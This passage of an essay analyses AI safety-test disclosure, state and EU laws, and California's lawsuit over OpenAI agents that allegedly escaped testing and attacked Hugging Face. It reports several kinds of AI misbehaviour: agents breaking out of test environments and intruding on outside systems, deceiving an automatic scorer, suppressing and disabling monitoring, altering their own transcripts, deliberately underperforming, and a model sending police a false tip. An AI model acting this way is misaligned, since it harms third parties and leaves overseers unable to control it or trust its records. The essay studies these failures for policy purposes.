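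Bowen and colleagues tested their approach on four models. They first asked weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough to get past the models' safeguards. GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of these correctly. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. A report that gave only the knowledge scores would have made the two models look equally dangerous.

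The researchers did not have versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the harmless questions as a substitute. They also chose their danger thresholds only for illustration, and labs have since replaced all four models. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Safeguards can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover the platforms contractors used to give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. A test with the filters on would not have shown what those people could obtain.

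A model tested without safeguards doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues note that the version with safeguards did better on two of OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, perhaps because training a model not to refuse also makes it slightly less capable. This is another reason to report both scores. For Astra's know-how test, the score of a version that never refused would be more informative than a score that counts 16 refusals as correct answers.

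### Which doubts only the transcripts can settle

A report that met STREAM's standard would let readers judge whether a test had enough questions, whether the comparison with experts was fair and whether the safeguards were on. If the lab had given its thresholds to an outside body before the test, readers could also be confident that the lab had not changed them afterwards. Readers would still have to trust the lab's figures, but an independent evaluator could confirm them without publishing any answers.

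For a multiple-choice test, the transcripts might add little, because a table showing whether the model got each question right, got it wrong or refused it would allow many of the same checks. The lab could number the questions without printing them, which would avoid both contamination and most of the hazard. Readers could see, for example, whether a newer model refused questions that an older one answered correctly.

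Long answers are harder to summarise. STREAM requires labs to report how often graders agreed, but graders who follow the same faulty answer key can agree and all be wrong. Only someone who reads the answers can find such mistakes, as the Princeton team did when it corrected CORE-Bench's grading by hand. In biology, the reader needs to be a specialist and usually needs to be vetted.

Transcripts matter most when the model works as an agent. The score on OpenAI's protein-binding test would have been misleading until someone noticed the telltale label, even if the company had reported the format, human baseline and uncertainty perfectly. A summary can include only the problems its writers know about. It can also miss a model deliberately doing badly, which METR's monitors could rarely detect without access to the model's reasoning.

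STREAM could deal with part of this by requiring labs to report how many transcripts people read, how they chose them and what faults they found. One of its sample texts describes testers checking transcripts for spurious failures, but the checklist has no item for this check. For the most dangerous tests, an outside specialist could read a random sample and describe any faults in a statement that the lab publishes with the score.

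## Disclosure laws and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

STREAM is voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish some information about their safety tests. New York has passed a similar law, and several leading labs have signed a European code of practice. None of the three requires labs to publish transcripts, though labs that follow the European code must show some to officials.

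### What the laws require

Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's SB 53 as the first law in the country to regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, though a few scores and paragraphs could meet this requirement.

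New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep the records for years. The governor signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with language close to California's and removed the requirement to keep such detailed test records. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

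The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives labs a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments and results for each new model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
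| For authorities only | Incident reports, and regular summaries of the risks from models a lab uses internally | Much the same | The full framework and model report, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| What a lab may remove from public documents | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security or break the law | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
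| Access to test transcripts | None required | None required | Samples for the EU's AI Office |

In California, a lab that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. This description serves a similar purpose to the marked gaps that make a redacted transcript useful. The lab must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two texts. But these duties apply only to redactions in documents the law requires, so a lab that leaves out a transcript entirely doesn't have to explain why.

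Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. From 2027, the state's emergency services office will instead publish an anonymised annual summary. New York's act has a similar exemption, and EU officials must protect trade secrets in the material they receive. This secrecy makes labs more willing to be frank with the state, but it leaves outside researchers with nothing to check.

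The European code comes closest to requiring transcripts. A lab that has signed it must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and these can include the full record of an agent's run. The lab must also provide any run that substantially affects its view of the risk, and more random samples if the office asks.

Five randomly selected transcripts can reveal a common problem but will usually miss a rare one. In the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, about 30% of one model's transcripts consisted almost entirely of refusals. Five random transcripts would have included at least one of these 83% of the time. They would include an example of a fault that affects one run in a hundred only about 5% of the time, so the right to ask for more transcripts matters.

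A law that forced labs to publish transcripts would probably end up in court. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A lab would have at least as good a trade-secret argument against publishing reasoning text. Giving transcript samples to officials who must keep them confidential avoids much of that objection.

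Outside auditors may soon provide another check. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire them by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. How useful the auditors are to the public will depend on whether they can read transcripts and publish what they find.

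### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer counts if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

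The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, but whether that met the last definition is debatable. The EU code fits the attack better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, with a five-day deadline for a first report. The lab must still describe the outputs that led to the incident, but it can do so without handing over the log.

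After the attack, OpenAI proposed changes to SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a commentator who thought that the changes could give OpenAI an advantage over competitors, but that such protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned that small companies often could not afford to comply.

### California's claims against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. It also relies on a second statute, which lets officials sue to end a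 public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The alleged nuisance is the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to anyone connected to the internet.

The cover page does not mention SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to base a claim on a breach of another law. OpenAI's published commitments matter to the case either way. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta alleges that the company failed to provide the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks.

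In February, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies, the Midas Project, had made a similar complaint. It accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments by the way it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" risk category for hacking (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied breaking the law. SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, because it is harder to catch a company breaking them.

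Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh. OpenAI may therefore owe far more for its statements about safety than for the incidents.

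### What the state took from published accounts

Much of Bonta's case relies on OpenAI's own disclosure to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta contrasts this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had made public. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, treats all 81 as undisclosed, which cannot be right if 27 were public.

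The complaint's figures for how many agents used the message board and how many joined the attack match those METR published in August. Bonta also cites later publications, and *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

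Bonta does not accept OpenAI's version of events as complete. In the complaint, he calls the company's statements "self-serving" and disputes that the attack was an unforeseeable case of rogue AI. He also says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In OpenAI's published timeline, the company noticed suspicious activity the day before linking it to Hugging Face. The two accounts may be compatible if a message from Hugging Face prompted the link. Internal alerts and emails could settle the question, but the agents' transcripts probably could not, because they record what the agents did, not what OpenAI's staff noticed.

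Staff may have had little chance to notice anything directly. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many leading companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

The argument over disclosure is now part of the lawsuit. Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Bonta also accused the company of failing to give details of dozens of other incidents. That accusation is more serious than the gap between 27 and 80 alone. OpenAI may define a reportable incident more narrowly than the state does, and some of the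 unpublished cases may be trivial, but nobody can judge either from a total.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent reports and the company's stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would continue to work with Bonta's office. Other labs have had similar incidents, as Anthropic's reports show. That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does not answer the claim that the company described them inaccurately.

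The case has barely begun, and Bonta has not proved any of the allegations. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated them in a newsletter six days after filing the suit.

### How a court can obtain and use a transcript

A lab cannot keep a transcript out of court by declining to publish it. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a judge can order a party to produce them. Trade secrets in a record rarely prevent this, but the judge usually limits who may read the material and keeps it out of the public file.

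In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against the company. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

Companies must also keep relevant records once they can expect a lawsuit. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) describes a letter that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, sent in early August. They asked OpenAI to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion (State attorneys general, 2026). That request is broad enough to cover the transcripts METR was then reading and the private version of METR's report, which contains more than 100 passages of reasoning. OpenAI's limit of thirty published passages would not necessarily prevent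 a judge from seeing the rest.

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, the day the company sent METR its last redactions. OpenAI must have expected legal trouble while it negotiated the report, but the timing does not show that this expectation influenced the redactions.

Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. An exception covers an opponent's own statements, so the state can use OpenAI's reports and blog posts against it. Courts have yet to settle how to treat a model's reasoning. California's Supreme Court held in 2014, in a case about a traffic camera, that a machine's output is not hearsay because only a person can make a statement. However, a language model's output is much more like testimony than a photograph is.

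The state may not need to prove that the agents' reasoning was sincere. During the attack, one agent wrote of "a massive real HF security breach." This is weak evidence about the model's state of mind but much better evidence about what OpenAI could have detected, because the sentence was in the company's records and a monitor searching for such phrases could have raised an alarm.

OpenAI could also argue that particular logs are unreliable, because agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR's team examined. Cryptographic fingerprints of the logs would help both sides in such a dispute.

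Two legal rules protect some of what a company produces after an incident. Under the first, nobody in California can use a safety improvement made after an event to prove that the company was negligent or otherwise at fault for it. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after announcing the pause on September 25 and resumed on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire. It could argue that the pause was a precaution, so the state cannot use it as proof of fault. The rule does not cover the transcripts of the original event, and courts have often distinguished between a repair and the investigation that led to it.

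The second is lawyer-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that the privilege covers those communications but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot make an existing transcript secret by emailing it to its lawyers. An investigator's report may not qualify either. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had arranged the work, but the court reasoned that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

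Labs that want legal privilege to cover an investigation therefore tend to let lawyers run it and to restrict who sees the results. That is a bad way to learn from an incident, because engineers at other labs who could use the findings will never see them, and sharing a privileged analysis with an evaluator such as METR could end the protection.

### When a summary misleads customers or investors

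A lab that publishes less still faces legal risk, because a selective summary can be deceptive even if each sentence is accurate. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that a statement was likely to mislead the public, not that a particular customer relied on it or lost money. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

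A lab that publishes its evidence can more easily claim the good-faith exception. Anthropic's first explanation of its July incidents was wrong, but the company published a passage that suggested otherwise and later publicly withdrew the explanation. A lab that had seen the same passage and left it out would find it harder to claim good faith.

Other states already use consumer law against AI companies. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. That case concerns a consumer product rather than a hacking test, but the legal argument would be similar if a lab praised a model's safety while withholding the worst transcripts.

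Anthropic has had another reason to be careful since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which describes the company to investors, is materially misleading. They do not have to prove intent to mislead, but they must show that the missing information was important to an investment decision, which most transcripts would not be.

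A warning that something could happen can also mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2018, Google found a fault that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and did not announce it. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept telling investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI company would face the same objection if it warned investors that its models "could" attack outside systems when they already had.

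Plaintiffs can also use a company's frank warnings against it. On November 10, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover. Within days, four nonprofits cited this in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites executives' public statements about AI's dangers, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. The nonprofits face a harder task than Bonta because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property.

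A company in this position may be tempted to give investors long, general warnings and say as little as possible about particular tests. Such warnings protect it from some lawsuits but contain nothing readers could check.

### Duties to people who appear in the logs

A transcript of a real attack may also contain other people's information. Hugging Face said that OpenAI's agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. In their complaint, the nonprofits mention unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. If an agent copied patients' records into its log, a lab could expose those records again by publishing the log.

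Privacy law sometimes requires labs to redact transcripts. Where European data protection law applies, a lab needs a lawful reason to publish personal data and should include no more than its purpose requires. Replacing a name with a code may not be enough if other details still identify the person.

Labs also have contractual duties of confidentiality. A company that builds hacking exercises may forbid labs to publish the solutions, and a customer may forbid them to reveal the customer's code. Sharing a log abroad can raise export-control questions like those in the Dutch dispute over the bird flu paper. These are good reasons to remove particular passages or to give some readers a fuller version, but they hardly justify withholding a run that took place entirely in a fictional company, where there is no third party to protect.

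The people affected by an incident usually need prompt, private notice and enough of the log to find out what happened to them, rather than publication.

### Philadelphia's complaint and the labs' promises

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the false tip that led the Philadelphia police to complain of a two-month delay. It sent the tip in July 2026 to a police website about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam.

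None of the three sets of rules would clearly have required a faster report. The tip led to no deaths or injuries, so it falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident. California's reports also go to the state's emergency services office, not to the victim, so even a timely report might not have reached Philadelphia's detectives.

The 15-day period would not have helped much either, because it starts only when the lab discovers an incident. A lab that rarely searches its transcripts could take months to discover one and still meet the deadline. A useful rule would also specify how often a lab must search its records, and would require it to warn anyone its models had deceived or whose systems they had accessed. In this case, a short message with the text of the tip would have been enough, and Anthropic could have sent it without publishing any of the transcript.

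Anthropic has since promised regular reports on unintended actions by its models, with stated criteria for what it includes. OpenAI pledged in September to create a framework for disclosing incidents and has begun publishing reports on misaligned behaviour. Mills reports that OpenAI also announced on the day California sued it that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

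Stated criteria make a count of incidents meaningful. The dispute over OpenAI's 27 public incidents and more than 80 admitted ones would be much easier to resolve if the company had published its definition of an incident beforehand. The criteria should also cover near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment but stopped before doing damage. Neither company's promise commits it to releasing transcripts. For each category, a lab could publish the total, a short description of every serious case and one complete log chosen at random from those it could safely release.

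### Whether disclosure should bring legal protection

Labs could argue that California has punished openness. OpenAI invited outside investigators, told the state about more than 80 incidents and published research on its monitoring problems. Bonta used this information in the complaint. A cautious lawyer might advise another company to search its logs less thoroughly and record less of what it finds.

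Legislators could respond by protecting companies that disclose in good faith. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a broad version of this protection, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from many civil lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing each model and the instructions that govern it, and give a written reason for any redaction. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

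The main objection to the proposal is that it would still protect ordinary negligence. Someone harmed by a careless developer could lose the right to compensation because the developer had published accurate paperwork. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, such a rule could reward OpenAI for describing an insecure test environment after agents had escaped from it. It would also weaken the incentive to secure the environment beforehand.

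A narrower approach protects the report but leaves the company liable for what it did. Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, nobody can use the report a company files as evidence in court or demand drafts written solely to prepare it. Courts can still obtain the company's original logs. Under a similar rule, a lab could give the authorities a candid analysis that its opponents couldn't use as evidence in court, and an injured party could still build a case from the transcripts.

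This kind of protection should not cover public statements. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people depends on what the company told them, so a rule that kept its published reports out of court could make deception almost impossible to prove. A company should also get the protection only if it reports on time, preserves every relevant transcript and warns those affected, so one that hid an incident for months would not qualify.

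It is hard to know how much difference even the narrow version would make. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a great deal in 2026 without it, partly because Hugging Face and other victims could have made the incidents public themselves. The protection would matter most for incidents that nobody outside the lab has noticed, where the lab's lawyers have the strongest reason to advise silence.
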